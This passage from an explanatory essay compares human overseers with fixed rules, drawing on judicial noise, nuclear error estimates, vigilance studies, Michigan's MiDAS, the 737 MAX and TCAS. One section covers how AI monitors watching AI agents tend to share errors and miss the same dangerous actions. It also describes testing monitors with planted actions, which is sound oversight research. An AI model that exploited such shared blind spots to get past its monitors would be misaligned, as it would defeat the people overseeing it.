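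A noise audit doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a site could run one on dangers that have never occurred. For the same reason, it can't show which overseers are right.

The book also reanalyses a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years for the same offender. Some of this variation arose because some judges were harsher overall (a standard deviation of 2.4 years), and the rest because judges disagreed about which offenders deserved harsher treatment (also 2.4 years). The squares of these figures add, so the combined standard deviation was 3.4 years.

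A manager could reduce the first kind of disagreement by telling overseers how strict or lenient they are compared with their colleagues. The second kind is harder to reduce, because an overseer who is average overall may still be lenient about a particular danger.

### The same person on different days

Each judge in that study sentenced each offender only once, so the second figure includes any variation within a single judge. To separate that from differences between judges, researchers have to show the same person the same case twice. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2012) had 72 fingerprint examiners judge 25 pairs of prints again about seven months after first judging them. The examiners repeated their earlier decision 90% of the time when the prints came from the same finger, and 86% of the time when they didn't. They repeated none of their four false matches, but repeated 30% of the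 errors in which they had wrongly ruled out a match. A second look by the same person would therefore catch many mistakes, but far from all.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people to guess facts, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then to guess again. Because people tend to repeat their own errors, averaging someone's two guesses improved accuracy by about a tenth as much as averaging one guess with a stranger's, or a third as much if the second guess came three weeks later.

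Kahneman and colleagues conclude that variation within a person is usually smaller than the lasting differences between people. This matters for the case for fixed rules, because a manager can measure a lasting difference and act on it by retraining an overseer or giving them different work. It is much harder to predict when a good overseer will have a bad night.

### The hungry judges

The best-known study of how much one person's decisions vary probably exaggerates the variation. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break, and the rate returned to about 65% afterward. Many people concluded that the rulings depended on when the judge had last eaten.

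Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to succeed, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner (2016) pointed out that granting a request took longer than refusing one, about seven minutes against five. If judges avoid starting a long case shortly before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be short ones, and therefore refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce a substantial part of the drop without any change in the judges' standards.

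The size of the effect is another reason to doubt it. Daniël Lakens (2017) argued that if hunger changed decisions this much, everyone would have noticed it in daily life. Better-supported effects of time at work are smaller. Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2015) studied more than 4,000 hospital staff and found that the share of required occasions on which they washed their hands fell by about 9 percentage points over a 12-hour shift. That drop is large enough to matter in a hospital, but much smaller than a fall from 65% to zero.

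### Putting numbers on health and training

Nuclear engineers need a figure for human error when they calculate the risk of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used a method called SPAR-H, which treats an operator's tiredness or inexperience as a multiplier on a standard error rate. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, set out five steps:

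1. The analyst decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, including simply deciding to act, and action means carrying out the decision, for example by turning a dial. Nearly all tasks involve both. The standard error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.
2. The analyst rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of equipment and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. A factor stays at its normal value unless there is good reason to think that it strongly affects performance.
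3. The analyst multiplies each standard probability by the multipliers for these factors, and then combines the results for diagnosis and action.
4. If one error makes another more likely, for example because the crew has misunderstood what is happening, the analyst raises the probability of the second.
5. The analyst does not normally let any probability fall below 0.00001. A man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour, so a much lower figure for human error would not be credible.

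Operators count as having low experience if they have less than about six months of relevant work or training. Their fitness is "degraded" if they can still do the job but less well, perhaps because of a fever, cold medicine that makes them drowsy, long hours or bad news from home. If they can't do the job at all, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1.

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the values. Degraded fitness multiplies both error probabilities by 5. Low experience multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 10 and of an action error by 3. If every other factor is normal, a tired new operator has a diagnosis error probability of 0.01 × 5 × 10, or 0.5, and an action error probability of 0.001 × 5 × 3, or 0.015. The task fails if either goes wrong, so

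probability of failure = 0.5 + 0.015 − (0.5 × 0.015) ≈ 0.51.

| Operator | Diagnosis error | Action error | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested and trained | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Tired and trained | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Rested and new | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| Tired and new | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.508 |

By these figures, the tired newcomer is about 46 times as likely to fail as the rested, trained operator. This gap appears to support fixed rules strongly, and it also shows how much a site can gain by managing its staff. Suppose a tired newcomer is in charge on one shift in ten and a rested, trained operator on the other nine. The average probability of failure is then about 6%, and the newcomer's shifts account for more than four-fifths of it. If a rested, trained operator covers every shift, the average falls to 1.1%.

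#### How far to trust the estimates

The multipliers have a weak basis. According to Boring and Blackman, the developers took many of the values from an older handbook and filled the gaps with expert judgement. The developers found little evidence on degrees of unfitness, so the first version simply multiplied the error rate by 25 for anyone unfit. The factor of 5 for degraded fitness came later and is slightly more pessimistic than the value in another method they consulted. In the handbook, inexperience only doubles the error rate under some kinds of stress, much less than the method's factor of 10 for diagnosis. Boring and Blackman say the method "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates" (HEP is human error probability).

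It is also unclear whether the effects of several factors multiply. If tiredness and inexperience each added a separate risk, the tired newcomer's probability of a diagnosis error would be 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.14 instead of 0.5. Multiplying can also give odd results when several factors combine. Whaley and colleagues apply a correction if the multipliers push a probability above 1. High stress, which has a multiplier of 2, raises the newcomer's probability of a diagnosis error to exactly 1, so the correction doesn't apply. Extreme stress, which has a multiplier of 5, raises it to 2.5, which the correction reduces to 0.72. Taken literally, the guidance therefore makes an operator under extreme stress less likely to fail than one under high stress.

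Researchers have tested these methods by asking analysts to predict how crews would perform in simulated accidents, then comparing the predictions with what the crews did. An early international study used a research simulator in Norway. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) followed it with *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, which used crews at an American plant's simulator and had several teams of analysts apply each method. They attributed differences in the results to both the methods and the analysts, who disagreed, for example, about which factor to use for a particular effect and how to rate it. The estimates of human error are therefore rough, and so is any comparison between a person and a rule that relies on them.

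#### The method the regulator is moving towards

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners told staff to propose either a single method for estimating human error or guidance on when to use each method. The staff chose a single method, according to an NRC (2021) presentation. One result was IDHEAS-ECA, developed in 2019. Hunter, Pan and colleagues describe the NRC as exploring a switch from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA for assessing events and faults at plants (*Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*). By July 2023 the agency had used IDHEAS-ECA to analyse events that could have led to accidents, according to Xing (2023).

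IDHEAS-ECA considers five ways a crew can fail at a task. The crew may fail to detect the problem, understand it, decide correctly, carry out the action or coordinate with other teams. The method calculates the chance of running out of time separately. Hunter and colleagues apply it to an emergency in which a reactor has lost its normal means of removing heat, and operators must pump in water and open relief valves before the core is damaged. The analysts put the chance of a detection error at 0.003 because at least two sets of alarms compete for attention. They put the chance of misunderstanding at 0.001 and of an action error at 0.0001, and judged that the other two kinds of failure didn't apply. The total is about 0.004.

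The time calculation shows that variation between crews can create risk even when the typical crew is fast enough. Hunter and colleagues assumed that a typical crew would need 5 minutes and have 20 available. If about one crew in twenty took longer than 10 minutes, the chance of running out of time would be 0.0005. If one in twenty took longer than 15 minutes, it would be 0.02, about 40 times as high, although the typical crew would be no slower. They preferred the narrower spread, partly because of simulator data, and their total failure probability for the task remained about 0.004. The NRC's existing risk models use 0.02 for the same task. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their figure could also rise to about 0.02 if operators hesitated while trying to restore the backup water supply, which had also failed. IDHEAS-ECA sets out its assumptions more clearly than SPAR-H, but the result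 still depends on the analyst's judgement.

### Attention over time

During the Second World War, British commanders worried that radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Each observer watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, and pressed a key when it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times each half-hour. Observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 28% in the last half-hour of a two-hour watch.

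The decline disappeared when observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Telling them after each signal whether they had caught it also helped. Whaley and colleagues similarly tell nuclear analysts, as a rule of thumb, that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring.

Later reviewers have questioned both what declines and how widely the finding applies. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek (2016) argued that much of the evidence for a loss of sensitivity could be explained in other ways, such as observers becoming less willing to report a signal. Signal detection theory calls this a change of criterion, and reminding observers how serious a miss is might be enough to reverse it. Peter Hancock (2013), in "In Search of Vigilance", went further and argued that experimenters partly create the decline by giving people dull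 tasks they have no control over.

A trial of almost 1.2 million women in English breast screening supports some of this doubt. Two people read each woman's X-rays, usually in batches of about 35. If both grew less attentive during a batch, they would tend to miss the same cancers near the end. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) therefore had the second reader go through some batches in reverse order, so that the two would be freshest on different women. The change made no significant difference to the number of cancers found, and detection did not fall as readers worked through a batch.

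Differences between the two tasks may explain this. The screening readers were trained professionals who worked at their own pace, so they could spend longer on a difficult image. Mackworth's observers had one second and could not look again. A person who watches a gauge for hours, or waits for an AI agent to do something wrong, may be more like Mackworth's observers. Someone who answers a stream of requests faces a different problem, approval fatigue, which "People and automated checks as monitors of AI agents" covers.

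### Making people more predictable

Supporters of human oversight could reply that an organisation can reduce the variation it finds without replacing its staff. Several remedies work at least some of the time, though their benefits are often smaller in everyday use than in the first trials.

Checklists are the most famous way to make people's work more consistent. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied hospitals across Ontario that adopted such checklists because the government expected them to. Deaths there went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. The results may differ partly because the first hospitals had chosen to take part and received help in using the list properly. If staff tick a checklist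 without reading it, it may do little more than make their paperwork consistent.

Guidelines can also narrow the differences between people while still letting them decide. In 1987 the United States introduced sentencing guidelines that gave federal judges a range for each combination of offence and criminal record. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) estimated that the expected difference between two typical judges fell from 17% of the average sentence to 11%. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and Crystal Yang (2015) found that differences between judges then roughly doubled. Some of the lost variation may have been useful, since judges complained that the mandatory ranges stopped them from considering a defendant's circumstances. A noise audit can't show whether they were right, because it measures only disagreement about identical cases.

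Screening for poor health works best when a treatment exists. An American trucking company tested its drivers for sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing at night and leaves people sleepy during the day. Stephen Burks and colleagues (2016) found that drivers with the condition who never used the treatment had serious preventable crashes at about five times the rate of comparable drivers. Those who used it crashed about as often as drivers without the condition. The study was not randomized, and people who ignore medical advice may be less careful drivers anyway, so treatment probably explains only part of the gap.

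Shorter shifts don't always reduce errors. In a 2004 trial led by Christopher Landrigan, junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional rota, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shorter shifts. Tiredness had a real effect, though one far below SPAR-H's factor of 5. But in a 2020 trial by Landrigan and colleagues in six children's intensive-care units, doctors on shorter shifts made more errors, 97 per 1,000 patient-days against 79. They were also looking after more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A site that shortens shifts without hiring more people may therefore overload its overseers and lose the benefit of their being less tired.

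A second person helps less than it seems to. If two rested, trained operators each fail with probability 0.011 and their errors are independent, both fail about once in 8,000 occasions. Whaley and colleagues warn that errors are likely to be linked when a checker stands at the operator's shoulder, knows and trusts the operator, and doesn't use a form. For a "moderate" link, SPAR-H uses a formula from the older handbook:

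probability that the checker also fails = (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7,

where *p* is the checker's usual probability of failure. With *p* at 0.011, the checker misses about 15% of the operator's errors, and both fail about once in 600 occasions. The second person still cuts the risk by a factor of between six and seven, but independence would have cut it by a factor of 90. A site can get closer to independence by having the checker work from the instruments, without first hearing what the operator thinks.

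Averaging several independent judgements reduces noise but leaves any bias they share, as explained in "When variation in an overseer raises risk". Averaging works best when the people are about equally accurate. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2016) combined doctors' diagnoses of breast and skin cancer and found that a pair of doctors did better than the more accurate of the two only when their accuracy was similar. If one was much more accurate, adding the other's opinion made the result worse.

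## How fixed rules fail

Combining several people's judgements works because people tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of a fixed rule all make the same mistake whenever the same kind of case comes up. The harm from a flawed rule depends on how many such cases arise before somebody notices the flaw.

### A wrong rule applied thousands of times

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to process benefit claims and decide which claimants had committed fraud. Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that one aim was to save money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff.

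The software used logic trees, in which each answer led to another question or to a verdict. If a claimant did not return a questionnaire, the verdict was fraud, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Justia's summary of a federal appeals ruling. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud verdict. The state's Auditor General, quoted in Gerdes's *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (2016), objected that claimants could deny lying, tick a box saying they needed the money, and still receive a finding of fraud. The auditors checked 60 findings, and 46 concerned people who had not answered the agency's request for information.

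Failing to reply was weak evidence of guilt, because the agency often wrote to people months after they had stopped claiming benefits. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes a claimant, Teddy Broe, who said he missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. The agency assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and took his tax refunds before deciding he had done nothing wrong. State law allowed penalties of up to four times the overpayment, so a person overpaid $6,000 could owe $30,000.

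The best-documented fault was that the agency spread each worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Employers reported pay by the quarter, but people claim unemployment benefits by the week. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven. His $6,000 averages about $462 a week, so he appears to have earned $462 in each of the seven weeks for which he truthfully reported no earnings. The same thing can happen to anyone who works for part of a quarter and claims for the rest, as many newly unemployed people do.

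Kevin Grifka, an electrician who lost his job in February 2014, was one of them. Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, who studied and represented claimants, described his case in a 2015 memo that Gerdes reprints. The agency billed him for more than $12,000 and took $9,000 from his tax refunds.

In August 2017, the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

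| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The table is not a controlled comparison, so it does not establish that investigators halved the error rate. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and those that went to investigators may have had stronger or different evidence of fraud from the start. The agency also reviewed many of the computer-only cases in 2016 and the others in 2017, and its reviewers may not have applied the same standard in both years.

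Investigators also let the wage error through. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 staff-handled findings it reviewed. Wage averaging was the reason for 72% of those reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice. Human review gives little protection against a mistaken policy if the reviewers follow it too. The 72% covers only staff-handled cases, so it doesn't show how many computer-only errors came from averaging.

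Many accounts give an error rate of 93% instead of 85%. Michigan Public's *State review* reported the 93% figure in December 2016, when the state had reviewed only some of the cases. If that early batch contained about 20,000 of the 40,195 computer-only findings, the reversal rate for the rest must have been about 77%. There was no reason to expect the two rates to match, because the early batch was not a random sample. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 errors, but the completed review reversed about 44,000.

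A reversal overturned the finding of fraud but did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to cheat. The agency had an interest in describing its mistakes that way. However, it also reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so missing records may have led it to reverse some correct findings of fraud. The review covered only people the agency had accused, so it could not show how many frauds the system missed.

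The 85% is also the share of accusations that were wrong, not the share of honest claimants whom the agency accused. A high share of false alarms can be acceptable when a miss would be a disaster, as with the fuel tank. Overpaying a benefit is not a disaster, but a false accusation of fraud can be one for the person accused. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* lists foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies among the consequences. The same logic trees might have been reasonable for choosing which cases an investigator should look into first.

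### Acting on a false reading

Some of the errors in Michigan may have come from the data and not the rules. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the Detroit Free Press obtained records that pointed to a fault in importing data into MiDAS, so the agency often accused people without all the information it needed. Even a correct rule gives the wrong verdict when its input is wrong, unless the designers included a way to detect bad input.

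The Boeing 737 MAX lacked such a check. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise too easily when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor showed a steep angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. If the pilot corrected this and the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

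On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, Indonesia's accident investigators found. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Each aircraft had a second, working sensor that MCAS did not use.

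MCAS did what its designers had specified, but they had relied on pilots to recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The rule's safety therefore depended on how quickly pilots reacted, and Boeing had evidence years before the first crash that they might be too slow.

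The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a redesign in November 2020 and described it in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The new software compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now lowers the nose only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

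When two sensors disagree, the system can tell that one is wrong, but not which one. Turning MCAS off is then sensible because a pilot can fly the aircraft much more safely without it than with a version that keeps pushing the nose down. If the fuel tank's two level gauges disagree, the system should instead act and close the valve, because a late delivery does much less harm than an overflow. Where acting and failing to act are both dangerous, engineers often install three sensors and use the middle reading. None of these measures helps if a single fault affects all the sensors.

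### Whether several AI monitors fail together

A company that uses AI models to watch its AI agents could have several models check each action. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies seem more independent, but they learn from much of the same text, and their developers use similar methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of exam questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures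 differed.

This result doesn't translate directly to monitors. A monitor that can only allow or block has one way to be wrong about a dangerous action, so any two that are both wrong will agree. The important number is how often both miss the same action. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to this, which is how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It reports that the overlap tends to be larger among more capable models.

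Goel and colleagues also found that when one model grades the answers of others, it gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. If that carries over to monitoring, a monitor is most likely to approve an agent's mistake when it would have made the same mistake itself. The risk may be especially high for a company that buys its agent and monitor from the same developer.

The 2026 experiments on AI-written programs described in "When variation in an overseer raises risk" also support this, since voting among programs helped less when one model had written all of them.

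None of these studies tested monitors watching agents at work. The overlap could be smaller there if each monitor received different information, for example if one read the agent's plan and another saw only the changes it made to files. It could be larger if some dangerous actions look harmless to every model. A company can measure the overlap by planting dangerous actions and counting how many get past every monitor.

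### When people learn the rule

People who would gain from a violation may well take the checks into account, whereas a sensor doesn't break more often just because nobody is checking it. Game theorists have studied the problem of checking such people since the 1960s as the inspection game.

Let *g* be what a factory gains from a violation that nobody detects, *P* the penalty if an inspector catches it, and *q* the probability of a check. Assume that a check always reveals a violation. The expected gain from violating is then

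(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *P*.

The factory has nothing to gain on average if this is zero or less, which is true when

*q* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *P*).

If *g* is 1 and *P* is 9, checking deters violations when its probability is at least 10%. An inspector with time to visit only 10 factories in 100 can deter all 100, as long as each faces a 10% chance of a visit every time. If the inspector always visits the same ten, the same amount of work deters only those ten, because the other 90 have no chance of being visited.

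A fixed policy can avoid this by choosing at random which factories to inspect. The policy sets the probability at 10%, and a lottery picks the factories. An auditor can confirm that the lottery was fair, and everyone can know the rate, but no factory can foresee its own visit. Knowing the rate is useful, but people who praise rules for being predictable often also want each decision to be foreseeable, which would be harmful here.

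Writing the rate down in advance can also reduce violations. Suppose a visit costs the regulator 1 unit and a violation does 20 units of harm, all of which a visit would prevent. An inspector who decides each day whether to go out will do so only if at least 5% of factories are violating, since otherwise the visits cost more than they save. If every factory complied, the inspector would stop visiting and the violations would return. The only stable outcome is that the inspector visits 10% of factories and 5% of factories violate. A regulator that commits to a rate slightly above 10% can in theory eliminate violations with almost the same number of visits. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can gain by committing to a policy in advance.

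A single inspection rate doesn't suit every factory, because some gain more than others from breaking the rules. With the same penalty, a factory that gains 4 from a violation needs a 31% chance of a check to deter it, while one that gains 0.25 needs less than 3%. A uniform 10% rate is too low to deter the first and wastes visits on the second. An inspector who knows which factories are likely to break the rules could do better than the lottery.

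#### Factory inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of adding random inspections to those that officials chose themselves. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, which had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules required. Its officials chose which factories to visit, which let them concentrate on the worst polluters, but they could also have used this discretion to serve their own interests.

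*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, describes a trial of 960 heavily polluting plants. Inspections continued as before at 479 of them. The other 481 also received extra visits under a fixed rule, about three a year on average. The rule guaranteed each plant one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter.

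The extra random visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, since the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. When officials chose, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the results to model how the regulator chose plants. In simulations, the officials' visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

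The threefold difference comes from the model. The trial did not measure it directly, because the random visits were added to the usual inspections and no group of plants had only random visits. The trial is still evidence that removing an overseer's discretion does not always improve oversight. Officials who treated plants differently were mostly responding to real differences between them, which the lottery did not take into account.

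Low penalties may be another reason for the weak effect. In the inspection game, deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of a visit. If a regulator punishes only extreme violators, an ordinary violator has little to fear from being caught. With *g* at 1 and *P* at 0.1, the chance of a check would have to be about 91% to deter anyone, so going from one visit a year to three or four might change little.

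The trial shows that officials' judgement was better than chance, not that it was good. The regulator's information about pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A rule could also use the information the officials had. It could give plants with worse past readings a higher chance of inspection and keep a small chance for all the others. Such a rule might well have done better than the officials, since formulas have often matched or beaten experts who had the same facts, but the trial did not test one.

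### How long an error lasts

Supporters of fixed rules can reply that an error in a rule, once found, can be corrected everywhere at once, whereas people have to learn separately. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The next morning's crew did not know this and did not cut the power. By contrast, the redesign of MCAS applied to every 737 MAX that returned to service.

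Michigan also stopped its error with a single decision in August 2015, when its Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings statewide. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) adds that the agency agreed, in settling a federal lawsuit, to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks.

But by August 2015 the system had been running for 22 months. The number of wrong verdicts is roughly

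wrong verdicts per month × months until someone finds the error and stops it.

The agency later reversed about 44,000 findings, or 2,000 for each month of operation. If it had found and stopped the problem within three months, it would have had about 6,000 to reverse.

The problem should have been easy to find. When 85% of findings are wrong, the chance that ten picked at random will all be right is about one in 170 million. Anyone with access to the files could have discovered the problem in an afternoon during the first month. Another sign was the number of people suspected of fraud, which Charette reports rose fivefold soon after the launch. Judges also upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them on appeal between October 2013 and March 2015, according to an Auditor General's figure in the conference papers published with Gerdes. People who appeal are more likely than others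 to have a good case, but 8% is still remarkably low.

The agency had little incentive to look for errors. It presented the new fraud findings as a success, and its income from penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year, according to Charette. Kohl reports that the company that supplied the system maintained it was working as the state intended. The people who knew about the errors were claimants and their lawyers. In July 2015, Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that he kept seeing honest people charged with fraud, but he had no power to change the software. A rule's owner may therefore need someone outside the organisation, or at least someone who does not benefit from the rule's mistakes, to check a sample of its verdicts.

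Correcting the rule did not undo the harm it had already done. Grant Bauserman protested on time a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. The agency took his tax refund the following June and declared its finding void only at the end of September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court. The review of past findings lasted until August 2017 and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. A court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants in January 2024, Carr reports.

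A random sample of flights would have been almost useless for finding the flaw in the 737 MAX's MCAS software, because on nearly every flight the sensors worked and MCAS never had to act. To find it, someone would have had to feed the software a false sensor reading and see whether ordinary pilots could cope.

The correction was slow even after the Lion Air crash revealed the flaw. The FAA at first relied on pilots to handle a false activation, and ordered airlines to tell them how. According to the House committee, the FAA's analysts estimated in December 2018 that the aircraft could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The airliners kept flying until the second crash, three months later. The FAA then took another 20 months to approve the redesign.

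An organisation can also correct a faulty rule only in the systems it controls. In 2016, the year after Michigan switched off its automatic findings, the Australian government introduced a similar system for recovering welfare payments. The system spread people's annual income evenly over fortnights, much as Michigan's had spread quarterly wages over weeks, and the government demanded money from people whose earnings had varied. Charette reports that more than 20% of the people who received letters owed nothing or much less than the letter claimed. The government kept raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019.

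## Whether people who can overrule a rule improve on it

A faulty rule can stay in use for months or years, and a person with the power to overrule it could prevent some of the harm in the meantime. That person could also overturn correct verdicts. The broken-leg argument shows that people sometimes know something that a rule leaves out, but it doesn't show how often they use that knowledge well. Studies in aviation, courts, business and medicine have compared people's overrides with the rules' verdicts. In most of these studies people did worse than the rule, though some people and some kinds of override did better.

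### Pilots and the order to climb or descend

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which applies a fixed rule independently of air traffic control. It uses signals from nearby aircraft to predict how close each will come, and how soon. If one is likely to come too close, TCAS first announces "traffic, traffic". If the danger continues, it issues an order, called a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their orders, so that if one crew has to climb, the other has to descend. TCAS reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an order.

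On most aircraft, TCAS does not control the flight path. A pilot carries out its order by hand, normally starting within five seconds, and can override it by doing nothing. Crews get little practice. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted one order for every 6,567 flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. At that rate, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would receive one about every two years, and a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight.

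#### How often pilots comply

The same two researchers, from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, used a year of radar recordings to check whether pilots obeyed collision-avoidance orders. The latest edition of their study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), covers 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds. Published accounts of the study give very different compliance rates, mainly because the researchers measured compliance in two ways.

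| Share of orders followed correctly | Operators | Test of compliance, eight seconds after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | All | The aircraft has reached the required vertical speed |
| 55% | All | The aircraft has changed speed as much as it could, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react |
| 58.7% | Airlines and cargo | The same allowance for reaction time |

The 58.7% comes from Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, which attributes it to the EUROCONTROL study without explaining how it differs from the overall figure. Adding up the study's results for airlines and cargo operators gives 468 correct responses out of 798, or 58.6%. Combining the same two groups also reproduces Airbus's other figures, so Airbus almost certainly left out business jets and military aircraft. Business jets had a lower rate, 40%.

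The stricter test also found that pilots did the opposite of what TCAS ordered in 34% of cases, but that figure is probably far too high. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS orders it to level off. The pilot reacts after five seconds, then slows the climb at the standard rate of about 480 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the order, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute. The stricter test can record this as an opposite response, although the pilot did what the designers of TCAS expect.

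With the allowance for reaction time, opposite responses fall to 1%. In another 31% of cases the pilot moved the right way but too weakly, in 9% there was no clear response, and in 4% the pilot responded too strongly. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, recommends that airlines monitoring their own crews use the test with the allowance. So pilots refuse orders much less often than the 38% figure suggests. But even with the allowance, they correctly followed only about a third of orders to climb or descend, which are usually more urgent.

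Aircraft seem to pass closer together vertically when crews do not follow orders to climb or descend. Among aircraft that passed within a nautical mile of each other and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, the average vertical separation was 393 feet when the crew followed an order to descend and 250 feet when the crew did not respond. For orders to climb, the averages were 625 and 297 feet. These averages come from only 33 cases, and pilots may have ignored the orders that seemed least urgent.

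#### Why disobeying is not always a mistake

About 65% of the orders were to level off. Many of these arise when controllers and crews have done nothing wrong. If one aircraft is climbing quickly to 35,000 feet and another is flying level at 36,000, TCAS may predict a collision because it projects the climb forward and has no information about the crew's plan to level off. If the crew ignores the order and levels off as planned, the two aircraft pass safely.

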